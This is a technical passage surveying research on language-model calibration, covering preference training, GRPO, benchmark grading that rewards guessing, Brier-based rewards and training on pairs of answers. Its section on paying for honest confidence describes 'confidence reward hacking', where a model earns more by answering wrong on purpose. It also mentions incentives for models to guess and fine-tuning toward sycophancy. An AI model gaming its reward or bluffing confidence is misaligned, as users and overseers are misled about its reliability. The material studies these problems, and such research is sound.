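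This account predicts that the damage should depend on the kind of post-training. Instruction tuning on example responses still minimises cross-entropy, so it should do less harm than training on preferences. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of Mistral 7B: the base model, one tuned on examples, and one then trained with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from pairs of better and worse responses. The DPO version was significantly miscalibrated, and the other two were better calibrated. This result fits the prediction, but one family of models is not enough to confirm it.

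The theory also requires that a model can predict the distribution of its own answers before it starts writing. The researchers trained a small add-on to do this for Qwen base models on school mathematics, and it predicted better for the models that were better calibrated. A base model that reasons step by step usually can't predict its answer in advance, and base models reasoning this way were poorly calibrated on mathematics. They were underconfident, because their most common answer was almost always right but often made up only a modest share of the samples. Post-trained models that reasoned were underconfident on school mathematics and overconfident on harder problems, so an operator can't correct for post-training just by lowering every confidence estimate.

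A miscalibrated signal can also still be useful for ranking. Farquhar and colleagues got their average score of 0.79 for semantic entropy from chat models. Training that inflates confidence by a similar amount on every question matters mainly to an operator who uses a fixed threshold, as does a change of temperature.

### Why stated confidence drifts upwards

Training from human feedback usually relies on a reward model, which learns from pairs of responses to predict which one people prefer. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested how reward models score stated confidence. They took pairs of better and worse responses, added a request for a confidence score from 0 to 10 to each prompt, and added random confidence scores to the responses, from 7 to 10 for high confidence and from 0 to 3 for low.

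When two copies of the same response differed only in their confidence score, the reward models consistently preferred the copy with high confidence, even when the response was the worse of its original pair. When the worse response in a pair had a high score and the better one had a low score, the reward models picked the worse one much more often than they had without the scores. The reward formula implies that a model trained on these preferences will state high confidence more often, whether or not its answers improve.

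Leng and colleagues compared two pairs of models, each with one version from before preference training and one from after. On a set of common-sense questions, the earlier versions gave a range of confidence scores, while the later ones gave mostly high scores.

The calibration error, meaning the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy, is a poor measure of this drift. For a Llama model answering school mathematics problems with step-by-step reasoning, the error fell from 0.44 to 0.26 after training with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, while accuracy rose from 55% to 74%. If the model was overconfident at every level, its average confidence rose from about 98% to nearly 100%, and the error fell because the answers improved. After training, the model's confidence ranked right answers above wrong ones only 52% of the time, about the same as before.

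One of the repairs that Leng and colleagues propose removes the stated confidence s from the response before scoring it. It then compares the reward r with a running average m and pays

r + 2(r − m)(s − 0.5).

If the average reward is 1, a response whose original reward is 1.5 gets 1.9 when the model states 90% confidence and 1.1 when it states 10%. A response whose original reward is 0.5 gets 0.1 at 90% confidence and 0.9 at 10%. High confidence now raises the reward only for responses that are better than average. On the common-sense questions, this cut the Llama model's calibration error from 0.17 under ordinary PPO to 0.05, with almost the same accuracy. It brought stated confidence down to a sensible level, but the confidence scores ranked a right answer above a wrong one 58% of the time under both methods, so they were not much more informative about particular answers.

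The chat format itself may be another source of overconfidence. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense cite an earlier finding that instruction-tuned models are significantly more confident in an answer when the prompt presents it as their own output than when a user supplies it. If so, a model may give a different confidence percentage when an operator presents its answer as a user's suggestion than when the operator asks in the model's next turn.

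### Training on checked answers

Developers of reasoning models often replace the reward model with an automatic check, such as comparing the final answer with a key. The reward is usually 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a popular algorithm for this, samples a group of responses to the same prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. It then raises the probability of responses with above-average rewards and lowers the probability of those with below-average rewards.

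Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, trained Qwen3-8B this way on mathematics problems and tracked its confidence on a competition exam. Its average confidence rose steadily from 0.88 to above 0.98 and varied less and less between answers. Accuracy also rose, so they counted only the cases in which confidence exceeded accuracy. The average error on this measure grew from 0.312 to 0.362, which means the training made an already badly overconfident model somewhat more overconfident.

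One proof shows that rewarding correct responses, without some pressure to keep outputs varied, gives a model no reason to spread its probability over several responses. Its conclusion that the best strategy puts all the probability on a single correct response is too strong. If several responses are correct, any mixture of them earns the maximum reward, so a model asked to name something fire needs could answer heat, fuel and oxygen equally often without losing any reward. When the model doesn't know the answer, varying its responses does lower its average reward, because sampling the second-best guess earns less on average than always giving the best.

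The effect may also carry over to other subjects. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) reports that training on right-or-wrong rewards often worsens calibration and makes incorrect answers more common in other areas.

Post-training doesn't always measurably worsen calibration. In *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning*, Sahoo (2026) used GRPO to reward Qwen3-8B for agreeing with planted wrong answers and for sounding certain. After 750 steps, the calibration error of its token probabilities on multiple-choice exam questions had risen from 0.097 to 0.103, a difference that could easily be chance. The training was short and included a penalty for departing from the starting model, so this is weak evidence that longer training would be harmless.

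### How GRPO turns chance into certainty

A reward of 1 or 0 gives a model no incentive to report an honest probability, so overconfidence is unsurprising. Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, found that GRPO produces overconfidence even when the reward does favour honesty. They trained models to predict the probability of a random event, using as the reward the logarithm of the probability the model had assigned to the actual outcome. This is a proper scoring rule, so reporting the true probability maximises the expected reward.

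Dividing by the standard deviation causes the problem. Suppose an event happens 80% of the time, and the group contains two predictions, 80% and 90%. The 90% prediction's reward is 0.12 higher than the other's if the event happens and 0.69 lower if it doesn't. On average, its reward is lower by about 0.04 (0.8 × 0.12 − 0.2 × 0.69 ≈ −0.04).

With only two predictions, subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation always turns the rewards into +1 and −1, so the 90% prediction gets +1 in 80% of cases and −1 in the other 20%, for an average of +0.6. GRPO therefore reinforces it even though it is the worse forecast. A 99% prediction then beats a 90% one for the same reason. Dividing by the standard deviation makes the rare, large penalty for overconfidence count no more than the frequent, small gain. The signs would be the same under any scoring rule that gives a higher reward to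 the higher number when the event happens.

Bereket and Leskovec compared GRPO with PPO, which subtracts a learned estimate of the expected reward, and with RLOO, which subtracts the average reward of the other responses in the group. Unlike GRPO, neither divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. One test used synthetic questions in 20 categories, each with its own fixed chance of a "yes". In the other, Qwen3-4B predicted whether disturbing a given gene would strongly affect a measured property of cells, and they checked its predictions against real experiments.

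| Algorithm | Calibration error, synthetic | Calibration error, genes | Ranking, genes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.239 | 0.292 | 69% |
| GRPO without the division | 0.002 | 0.036 | 72% |
| RLOO | 0.002 | 0.040 | 72% |
| PPO | 0.005 | 0.038 | 72% |

On the synthetic questions, GRPO pushed every prediction to 1% or 99%, the lowest and highest values available, depending on which side of 50% the true chance lay. For example, a category with a 60% chance of "yes" ended at 99%. Accuracy depends only on whether a prediction is above or below 50%, so it was almost the same for all four algorithms, and a developer who monitored accuracy alone would have missed the problem.

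The uncertainty that GRPO removed here was aleatoric. The model had enough data to learn each category's chance, and more knowledge would not have made individual outcomes predictable. Removing the division fixes this case because the reward was already a proper score. It wouldn't by itself fix the training that Ma and colleagues describe, where the reward doesn't depend on confidence.

### Why guessing pays

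A model can also express ignorance by declining to answer. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that ordinary grading discourages this. Most benchmarks give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for both a wrong answer and "I don't know", so any guess with some chance of being right has a higher expected score than declining.

Two hypothetical models can each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly, and their guesses on the other 40 would be right 10% of the time. The model that answers "I don't know" to those 40 scores 60, and the one that always guesses scores 64. If each wrong answer loses a point, the guessing model's score drops to 28 and the other's stays at 60.

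With a penalty of L for a wrong answer and 0 for declining, a model that is right with probability c expects c − L(1 − c) from answering. This is positive only if

c > L/(1 + L).

The break-even confidence is 0 with no penalty, 50% with a penalty of 1, 75% with a penalty of 3 and 90% with a penalty of 9.

Training creates the same incentive if its reward matches the benchmark's scoring. Suppose a model is equally likely to guess and to decline, and its guesses are right 10% of the time. Guessing then earns an average reward of 0.1 and declining earns 0, so with β at 0.05, the reward formula raises the probability of guessing from 50% to 88%. Even developers who don't train on a benchmark use its scores to help choose among versions of a model.

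The journal version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), proposes stating the penalty for a wrong answer in each question, so that a model can adjust to it. In its tests of Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on the 4,326 factual questions of SimpleQA, the models declined to answer more often as the stated penalty rose, but not often enough. With penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero, so each would have done better by never answering.

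They also tried a simple safeguard that uses variation among samples. The model answers twice, judges whether the two answers agree, and declines if they don't. Under ordinary grading, this reduced errors but also accuracy, so a developer who cared about the headline score would leave it out. When the question stated a penalty for errors, the safeguard raised every model's score.

Kalai and colleagues add that a post-trained model should be poorly calibrated in one respect. Kalai and Vempala's theorem implies that a calibrated base model must invent facts at a certain rate. A model that says "I don't know" instead no longer matches the text it learned from, and users are better off. Lost calibration is a problem for anyone who reads token probabilities as confidence, but it doesn't by itself show that post-training made the answers less reliable.

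Even models from the same developer can differ greatly in how often they guess. Kalai and colleagues report that OpenAI's o4-mini answers almost every question on SimpleQA and is wrong more than three-quarters of the time. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini often declines to answer and makes far fewer errors, but its accuracy is slightly lower. When the questions state how they will be scored, GPT-5-mini becomes the more accurate of the two.

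This contrast suggests that developers can resist the incentive to guess. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, measures guessing by taking the questions a model fails to answer correctly and counting how often it gave a wrong answer instead of declining. This rate doesn't show how many questions the model fails, and it counts every wrong answer as a guess, including those that come from a misconception the model holds with high confidence. A penalty for wrong answers would discourage guesses but not those mistakes, because the model's estimated chance of being correct would be above the break-even point.

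### Paying for honest confidence

A more direct fix is to have the model state the probability that its answer is right, and to include the accuracy of that probability in the reward. Damani and colleagues do this with the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability c and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A right answer earns 1 − (1 − c)² and a wrong answer earns −c². A model that states 90% therefore earns 0.99 if it is right and −0.81 if it is wrong, compared with 0.75 and −0.25 if it states 50%.

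If an answer has a chance q of being right, the expected reward is

q − q(1 − c)² − (1 − q)c²,

which is highest at c = q. With a 60% chance of being right, stating 60% earns 0.36 on average and stating 90% earns 0.27. When the model is honest, the expected reward is q², so it also gains by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

Without the point for a correct answer, the reward can favor deliberately wrong answers. With the Brier score alone, an honest answer with 60% confidence earns −0.24 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence earns 0. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) call this confidence reward hacking in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* and show that it can arise on practical datasets. They prove that the combined reward prevents it only if the Brier score has no more weight than the point for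 correctness. If the Brier score has twice the weight, a model whose best answer has a 30% chance of being right earns −0.12 on average by answering honestly, so it again does better by answering wrongly on purpose.

Tan and colleagues also show that such rewards are closely related to the penalties Kalai and colleagues propose. Stating 70% confidence is like agreeing to answer every version of a question whose break-even confidence is below 70% and to decline the rest. The Brier-based reward is a weighted sum of the scores on all the versions, with more weight on those with low penalties.

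Other weights produce different biases. Under the Brier-based reward, being 20 points too confident or 20 points too cautious lowers the expected reward by 0.04. Another reward from the same paper gives c for a right answer and c + log(1 − c) for a wrong one. If the true chance of being right is 60%, stating 80% then lowers the expected reward by 0.08, while stating 40% lowers it by 0.04. A hospital might prefer this reward because it would rather have a model err towards caution. In the paper's experiments, models tended to err in the direction their reward penalised less.

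Training a model for calibration may reduce its accuracy. When Ma and colleagues applied Damani and colleagues' method to Qwen3-8B, calibration was substantially better than with GRPO, but accuracy on a mathematics competition was noticeably lower. They attribute this to a conflict between the two goals. In an overconfident model, high-confidence responses are also more often correct, so lowering confidence makes some correct responses less likely. However, their proof considers only the change in confidence, and a model can also close the gap between confidence and accuracy by getting more answers right.

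Their own method rewards the reasoning for reaching the right answer and separately rewards the stated confidence for being close to the results, measured by both whether the individual answer was right and the share of right answers in the group. The group matters because they measure closeness by the absolute difference, not its square. Under that measure, the best strategy for an answer with a 60% chance of being right is to state 100% if the confidence is compared with that single outcome, but 60% if it is compared with a group in which 60% of the answers were right.

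This method reduced Qwen3-8B's calibration error from 0.435 to 0.128 across five sets of math problems. Its accuracy matched GRPO's and was 4.3% higher than that of Damani and colleagues' method. Tan and colleagues point out that the reward isn't a proper scoring rule, so reporting confidence honestly isn't guaranteed to maximize the expected reward.

These repairs could also help with questions that have several right answers, where stated confidence tends to fall as the number of right answers grows. If any of heat, fuel and oxygen is a correct answer, a model that knows all three scores highest by stating 100% confidence in whichever it names.

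But the chance of being right is still a single number. A model that predicts heads for either the fair coin or the untested lopsided one should state 50%, and the Brier-based reward averages 0.25 in both cases. If the training included practice tosses, the model could learn to raise its forecast for the lopsided coin to 82% after seeing a head. That revision would raise the average reward, but reporting beforehand that the forecast is likely to change would not.

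## Training a model to report what it does not know

A second-order distribution can distinguish the fair coin from the lopsided one. Developers train models by comparing predictions with outcomes, but grading a model's second-order distribution this way fails when each question has only one recorded outcome.

### Why a single outcome can't reward honesty

If the grader applies log loss to the average of the reported distribution, the loss is 0.69 nats whichever way the toss lands, because the average is 50% for both coins. A model therefore gets the same score for the lopsided coin whether its reported distribution expresses uncertainty about the coin's bias or puts all its weight on 50%.

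A cleverer loss doesn't help. Let L(Q, y) be the loss for reporting the second-order distribution Q when the outcome is y. A forecaster whose average probability of heads is p̄ expects a loss of

p̄ × L(Q, heads) + (1 − p̄) × L(Q, tails).

The forecaster's beliefs affect this sum only through p̄. Someone who knows that a coin is fair and someone who knows only that it is biased, but not which way, both have a p̄ of 50%. They therefore expect the same loss from any report, and the same reports are best for both, so no loss can make honesty the only best choice for both.

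Some losses penalise honest reports of uncertainty. Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022), in *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation*, analysed losses that others had proposed for training models to report what they don't know. One kind computes an ordinary loss for every probability in the report and then averages the losses. An honest report on the lopsided coin gets a loss of 1.20 nats, the average of −log 0.9 and −log 0.1, while the false claim that the coin is certainly fair gets only 0.69. They prove that for log loss, the Brier score and other convex losses, the report with the lowest loss always puts all its weight on one probability. After two heads in three tosses, for example, that report is completely certain that the chance of heads is two-thirds.

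A common fix adds a penalty of λ × KL(Q‖uniform), which discourages the model's reported distribution, Q, from departing from an even spread over all possible chances. The reported doubt then depends on λ, even when the model has no doubt to report. Suppose a model has learned that a coin is fair, and training applies log loss and the penalty to every toss. The Q that minimizes the expected total loss gives each possible chance of heads, θ, a weight proportional to (θ(1 − θ)) to the power 1/(2λ). With λ at 1, this is a broad hump around 50% with a standard deviation of 0.25, not much narrower than the 0.29 of an even spread. With λ at 0.1, the standard deviation is 0.14.

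Bengs and colleagues set two minimal requirements: reported uncertainty should fall on average as data accumulate, and with unlimited data all the weight should end up on the true chance. They prove that a large enough λ violates the second requirement and a small enough λ violates the first. They concede that some values in between might be covered by neither proof.

In their simulations, they divided the possible chances of heads into 1,000 bins and computed the best report under the Brier score. After 100,000 tosses of a fair coin, the report was about as spread out as an even distribution over 3 bins with λ at 0.1, and over 29 bins with λ at 10. With λ at 0.00001, the report put all its probability in one bin after ten tosses. The reports with larger λ narrowed as tosses accumulated, at the rate expected if the penalty applied once to the whole sample. But they were almost equally wide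 for a fair coin and for one with a 5% chance of heads, although the same number of tosses gives an estimate more than twice as precise for the second coin.

*On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2023) extended the criticism. It considers two broad classes of loss, roughly those that push reports towards a single probability and those that push them towards an even spread. It concludes that neither contains a proper scoring rule, and notes that the two classes don't cover every possible loss. In the January 2023 version, the theorem is also too strong as worded. The Brier score applied to the average of the report meets the theorem's first set of conditions, yet it is proper, since no report does better than the honest one. It is not strictly proper, because many dishonest reports do equally well. Training would need a strictly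 proper loss, and no class contains one because only p̄ enters the expected loss.

### Grading an interval

Asking a model for a range of probabilities instead of a second-order distribution has a similar problem. Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane proved in 2012 that no score for lower and upper probabilities can be strictly proper if it is a single real number that depends only on the forecast and the outcome and changes continuously with the forecast.

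These assumptions conflict because intervals vary in two dimensions, one for each end. A continuous score can't take a different value at every point of a two-dimensional region, so at least two intervals must get the same score if the coin lands tails. If they also get the same score for heads, nobody has a reason to prefer either. Otherwise, one does better on heads and no worse on tails, so nobody has a reason to report the other. Precise forecasts avoid the problem because they vary in only one dimension.

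Two ways of adapting the Brier score to interval forecasts illustrate the conflict. If the penalty is the squared distance from the outcome to the farther end of the interval, [0, 1] always gets a penalty of 1 and a flat 50% gets 0.25, so a forecaster with no information does better by feigning precision. If the penalty uses the nearer end instead, [0, 1] always gets a penalty of 0, so no forecaster can do better than reporting it, however much they know.

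Calibration has the same weakness. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) defines a set of interval forecasts as calibrated if the number of events that happen lies between the sum of the lower probabilities and the sum of the upper ones. A hundred forecasts of [0.3, 0.7] are therefore calibrated if between 30 and 70 of the events happen, while a hundred forecasts of [0, 1] are calibrated however many happen.

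Philosophers disagree about what to give up. In *Scoring imprecise credences*, Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler use a slightly more general version of the theorem to argue that James Joyce can't keep both his view that beliefs are rational because of their accuracy and his view that sets of probabilities should represent them. *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts* (2025) lists a 2017 paper by Miriam Schoenfield among the related impossibility results. It also describes a reply by Jason Konek, who regards the lack of an exact counterpart to ordinary scoring rules as a feature of imprecision itself.

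Konek then constructed scores for imprecise forecasts using the Hurwicz criterion, a decision rule that takes an average of the best and worst cases whose weights someone has to choose. In the Brier example, putting three-quarters of the weight on the nearer end would give [0, 1] a penalty of 0.25, the same as a flat 50%, and a slightly different weight would favour one or the other. Christian Fröhlich and Robert Williamson (2024) argue that a forecaster may need to be imprecise when it doesn't know which losses its users face. They also find that good scores and good calibration go together for precise forecasts but not always for imprecise ones.

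These replies give imprecise forecasts a defensible role, but they don't give developers a loss that is enough on its own to make a model report honest intervals. The weight in a Hurwicz score acts much like λ does for second-order distributions, since it determines how much reported doubt gives the best score.

### Learning from pairs of answers

Bengs and colleagues attribute the difficulty to missing data, because a second-order report is about probabilities but the grader has only outcomes to check it against. They add that samples of the true probability can't exist even in principle, because it is a constant for any one question. That is right for a single coin, but in a box of 1,000 coins the chance of heads can differ from coin to coin, and tossing each coin twice gives evidence of how much it differs. If half the coins have a 90% chance of heads and the other half have a 10% chance,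 about 41% of the pairs will be two heads, compared with about 25% if all the coins are fair.

Johnson and colleagues train a model to report what it does not know by having it predict pairs of answers. Each question in the training data has two independent answers from the source that the model should imitate, such as labels from two people who looked at the same picture. The model learns to predict the first answer from the question alone, and the second from the question and the first answer. Johnson and colleagues compare showing the model the first answer to letting a student copy. An expert gains nothing from seeing someone else's answer, so a model that changes its prediction after seeing one must have lacked some knowledge.

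The model can now reduce its ordinary log loss by expressing its ignorance. For a lopsided coin, raising the forecast for heads from 50% to 82% after a head and lowering it to 18% after a tail cuts the average loss on the second toss from 0.69 to 0.47 nats. For a fair coin, any such change would increase the loss.

The size of the change measures how much the model doesn't know. Among the questions that the model can't tell apart, let c be the true probability of answer y, which may differ from question to question. A calibrated model's p(y) is the average of c. Its probability of getting y twice, p(y) × p(y given y), is the average of c², because the two answers to any one question are independent. The variance of c is the average of c² minus the square of the average, so

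variance = p(y) × (p(y given y) − p(y)).

For the lopsided coin, the variance is 0.5 × (0.82 − 0.5) = 0.16, so the standard deviation is 0.4, which is how far the possible chances of 0.9 and 0.1 each lie from 0.5. For the fair coin, p(H given H) is 0.5, so the variance is zero.

Johnson and colleagues prove that a model calibrated on pairs has second-order calibration, meaning that it correctly estimates both the average probability and how far the true probabilities vary around it. They also prove that every model with second-order calibration corresponds to exactly one calibrated model of pairs.

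The formula also works for questions with several right answers. Suppose knowledgeable people name heat, fuel and oxygen equally often as a part of the fire triangle, and the model has learned this. One person answering "heat" doesn't change the probability that the next person will, so p(heat) and p(heat given heat) are both a third and the variance is zero. Now suppose a question has one right answer, and the model has narrowed it down to three candidates and gives each a probability of a third. After seeing one of them as an answer, it should give that same answer a probability of 1 the next time. The variance is then 1/3 × (1 − 1/3), or 0.22. The entropy is 1.1 nats in both cases.

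One guarantee for a model that is calibrated on pairs limits how far its probabilities can be from the truth. For any β, p(y) differs from the true probability by √(variance/β) or more in at most a share β of cases. For example, if a model gives many coins a 50% chance of heads with a variance of 0.0005, setting β to 0.05 shows that at least 95% of those coins must have a true chance between 40% and 60%.

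The other guarantee concerns answers that the source would never give, which the paper calls statistical hallucinations. It uses the ratio

C = p(y) / p(y given y),

which equals the square of the average of c divided by the average of c². The share of questions on which c is above zero can't be smaller than this ratio, so the source would never give answer y on at most a share 1 − C of them. For the model choosing among three candidates, C is a third, and two-thirds of its guesses are wrong. For the model that knows the fire triangle, C is 1. A program can use C as a filter, for example by withholding any answer for which 1 − C is above 5%.

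A developer can also check the reported variance without trusting the model's calibration. The method scores heads as 1 and tails as 0, subtracts the forecast from each of two flips of the same coin, and multiplies the differences. With a forecast of 50%, matching flips give +0.25 and mixed flips give −0.25. Two flips of a lopsided coin match 82% of the time, so the average is 0.25 × (0.82 − 0.18) = 0.16. Johnson and colleagues use these products, computed on held-out pairs, to widen the model's error margins until they are valid, with no assumptions about the source. An earlier theorem by Rina Foygel Barber shows that such a guarantee is impossible with one outcome per question.

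### Images, digits of π and a frozen lake

The largest comparison used CIFAR-10H, a set of 10,000 small photographs, each labelled by more than 50 people. The task was to predict the share of people who would choose each of ten labels. A good method should distinguish photographs that people find ambiguous from those the model hasn't learned to recognise. The researchers trained their own models on pairs of labels and gave the rival methods the same labels one at a time. They also made a harder version, with extra classes and scrambled pixels in the middle of each picture.

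The table compares the variance each method reported with the actual squared error of its probabilities. Ideally the two would be equal.

| Method | Reported | Actual | Reported, harder version | Actual, harder version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs, network designed to detect unfamiliar inputs | 0.054 | 0.052 | 0.153 | 0.150 |
| Pairs, ordinary network | 0.052 | 0.068 | 0.134 | 0.154 |
| Ensemble of eight networks | 0.014 | 0.053 | 0.014 | 0.148 |
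| Epinet | 0.015 | 0.071 | 0.087 | 0.163 |
| Evidential deep learning | 0.053 | 0.430 | 0.031 | 0.418 |
| p(1 − p), assuming one right label | 0.142 | 0.065 | 0.682 | 0.161 |

The ensemble reported the same variance on both versions, although its error nearly tripled. Evidential deep learning, which uses one of the penalised losses that Bengs and colleagues criticise, reported about an eighth of its actual error on the standard version. The epinet underestimated its error on both versions. It comes from *Epistemic Neural Networks*, which judges models by joint predictions but trains them on single labels. Pair training lowered accuracy only slightly. The better of the two pair-trained models chose the original label 94.9% of the time, the same as the ensemble.

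Averages could match because errors cancel out, so Johnson and colleagues also grouped predictions by reported variance and measured the gap within each group. The gap was 0.009 for the better pair-trained model and 0.039 for the ensemble, the best competing method.

To test the method on text, they trained a small, 19-million-parameter language model from scratch on requests such as "Tell me about digit 24 of π". The target answers were randomly chosen true statements about the digit, such as "That's an even number" or its spelling. Early digits came up more often in training, so the model learned those and not the later ones.

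The model had learned that digit 236 is 8. It gave the sentence "That is 8" a probability of only 1.9%, because it could have worded the answer in many other ways. The probability stayed at 1.9% after the model saw the same sentence as a first answer, so C was 0.99. The model had not learned digit 2,506. For that digit, the probability of "That's an even number" rose from 2.5% to 4.8% after the model saw it as a first answer, giving a C of 0.53. A statement that the digit was six had a C of 0.29. It makes sense that C was lower for six, since a guess that a digit is even is right about half the time and a guess of six about a tenth of the time.

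Across the first 3,000 digits, the share of false statements was generally a little below the limit of 1 − C. The share left after filtering answers by C was similar to or lower than the share left after filtering by token probability or by how many sampled answers agreed. But the model wasn't perfectly calibrated. C should never exceed 1, but it was in the thousands for a few malformed answers, so the researchers recommend rejecting answers whose C is far from 1 in either direction.

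The third experiment simulated a walk to a goal near a frozen lake with an unsafe patch that moves each time. A model with 85 million parameters learned from pairs of routes by experts who always knew where the patch was, while the model saw it only half the time. Ordinary imitation would teach the model to cross at random when it couldn't see the patch, because the experts often crossed. With the filter set at 5%, the program took shortcuts across the lake when the patch was visible and walked around the lake when the patch was hidden. It also rejected a few safe routes.

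The language and navigation tests show that the mathematics works for long outputs as well as for labels, but they used artificial worlds with unlimited pairs and models that were tiny by current standards. It is harder to know whether a large language model can become calibrated on pairs of open-ended answers, and the malformed answers about π suggest where it would have trouble.

### Where the second answer has to come from

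A model's distribution over several answers to the same question can reveal its ignorance, which its distribution over one answer can't, but only if the answers it is trained on come from the source. A developer who lacks second answers can't substitute samples from the model. Suppose a model gives "Sweden" 60% and "Norway" 40% when asked which country Lake Vänern is in. Samples from separate conversations are independent, so after one "Norway" the chance of another is still 40%. A model trained on pairs of these samples would learn that p(Norway given Norway) is 0.4, and its estimated variance would be zero, as if the lake's location were a matter of chance. In real pairs, both answers to any such question agree, so p(Norway given Norway) would be 1 and the variance would be 0.24.

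Showing an existing chatbot its own answer and asking again doesn't solve this either. If a model has never trained on pairs of answers, its training didn't encourage it to learn how much one answer should change its forecast of the next. Its response may reflect only a tendency to repeat text in its prompt, which is also a weakness of tests that insert hints into a prompt.

In their paper on higher-order calibration, Ahdritz and colleagues name two settings where several answers to the same question are available. Companies that pay people to label data can show each item to more than one person, and developers who train a small model to imitate a large one can ask the large one the same question as often as they like. In the second case, though, the small model learns to report what it doesn't know about the large model's answers. If those answers are split between Sweden and Norway, a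 small model that reproduces the split exactly will report no ignorance.

Pairs of answers measure the gap between a model and its source, so they also can't reveal a misconception that everyone in a human source shares. The two answers in a pair must be independent. If a second doctor sees the first one's diagnosis before judging an X-ray, the two will agree more often, and a model trained on their opinions will overstate its ignorance.

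Some outcomes, such as whether a particular patient recovers, happen only once, so no second sample exists. Ahdritz and colleagues regard this as inherent to the task, not a fault of their method. A trivia question with one right answer doesn't need a second answer, because the second correct answer would be the same as the first. The variance is then p(1 − p), so pairs add nothing to the ordinary probability. Pairs are most useful for questions that may have several acceptable answers, on which semantic entropy does worst. Johnson and colleagues suggest collecting pairs for fine-tuning large models, which would be much cheaper than collecting them for all the training data.

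### More than two answers per question

Two tosses per coin reveal the average chance of heads and its variance, but not the whole distribution of chances. Suppose half the coins in one box land heads 90% of the time and the other half land tails 90% of the time. In a second box, 32% of the coins always land heads, 32% always land tails and 36% are fair. For both boxes, the chance that every toss of a coin lands heads is 50% with one toss, 41% with two and 36.5% with three. The boxes first differ at four tosses, where the chance is 32.8% for the first box and 34.3% for the second. The average entropy of a coin is 0.33 nats in the first box and 0.25 in the second, so the boxes contain different amounts of aleatoric uncertainty even though two or three tosses per coin can't distinguish them.

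Ahdritz and colleagues therefore define higher-order calibration. A model has this property if, across all the cases where it reports a given second-order distribution, the true probabilities follow that distribution. For the box of lopsided coins, the model would have to put half its weight on 90% and half on 10%. Its aleatoric estimate, the average entropy of 0.33 nats, is then correct on average over those coins. Its epistemic estimate, the remaining 0.37 nats, equals the average divergence of the coins' true chances from the 50% forecast. The theorem that establishes this makes no assumptions about how the data are generated, whereas the usual guarantees for Bayesian methods assume that the truth is among the model's hypotheses.

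A developer with k answers per question can check an approximation to this, called k-th-order calibration. Ordinary calibration is the case k = 1, and Johnson and colleagues' method is the case k = 2. The number of answers needed depends on the measure of uncertainty. Entropy requires more than two, but two are enough for 4c(1 − c), which is 1 for a fair coin and 0 for a certain outcome. This measure averages 0.36 in both boxes.

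An existing model can acquire this property without retraining. The developer groups cases on which the model makes similar predictions and collects k answers for each case in a sample from each group. The program then reports the collected proportions as the second-order distribution for the whole group. For yes-or-no questions with k = 2, the paper's bound implies that about 1,000 cases per group are enough to come within 0.1 of the correct distribution of pairs, with 95% probability. The number of cases needed grows quickly with k and with the number of possible answers, so the method suits short lists of labels better than free text.

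They tested it on CIFAR-10H, sorting the photographs into 100 groups by the model's top label and the probability it gave that label. Estimates of aleatoric uncertainty became more accurate as k increased, and raising k above two clearly helped. The photographs with the highest share of epistemic uncertainty mostly showed ordinary objects from odd angles or very close up, and people recognised them easily. Those with the most aleatoric uncertainty were mainly blurred or ambiguous, and the annotators disagreed about them.

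The guarantee applies to groups, not to single cases. A photograph of a truck from an odd angle gets the average uncertainty of its group, and coarser groups overstate the model's uncertainty. A developer with enough labels can use finer groups, but can't separate cases that the model doesn't distinguish.

### Testing whether imagined observations cohere

Language models already make a kind of joint prediction whenever they continue a series. Given a list of coin tosses, a model can generate the next toss, add it to the list and generate another. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, show how such continuations could reveal ignorance without any special training. If the model's predictions assume a fair coin, about half the tosses in every long continuation should be heads. If they assume a coin with a 90% bias in an unknown direction,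 some continuations should have about 90% heads and others about 10%.

Each generated toss stays in the prompt and can influence the next, unlike answers from separate conversations. The spread across continuations has a clear meaning only if the model updates coherently, so Falck and colleagues first test for that. They check the martingale property, which requires the forecast for the next observation to equal the forecast for any later one, averaged over the observations the model generates in between.

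The lopsided coin satisfies this condition. The forecast for heads is 50%, and after an imagined toss it becomes 82% or 18% with equal probability, which averages to 50%. If a model instead moved to 90% after a head and 18% after a tail, the average would be 54%, so imagined tosses alone would tend to raise its forecast for heads. Any Bayesian forecaster who treats the order of the tosses as irrelevant must have the martingale property, so a model without it isn't forecasting in that way.

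Passing the test doesn't prove that a model learns properly. A model that always forecast a 50% chance of heads, whatever the earlier tosses, would pass because its forecast never changes. Falck and colleagues therefore also check whether the spread across continuations shrinks as it should with more data. After 25 heads in 50 tosses, a forecaster who initially considered every bias equally likely should still be uncertain about the chance of heads by about 7 percentage points. That uncertainty should roughly halve with four times as many tosses.

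The tests covered Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and several OpenAI models from GPT-3 to GPT-4. When the models were given 50 coin tosses and generated 25 more, most results stayed within the range expected of a Bayesian, with GPT-4 the main exception. More results fell outside that range when the models generated 100 tosses. When the data were numbers from a bell curve, every model tested except GPT-3.5 clearly failed. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also failed on a series of invented patients, each with or without a symptom and a disease. The spread across continuations shrank more slowly than it should for Llama 2 and GPT-3.5, while Mistral and the largest GPT-3 model came closer to the correct rate.

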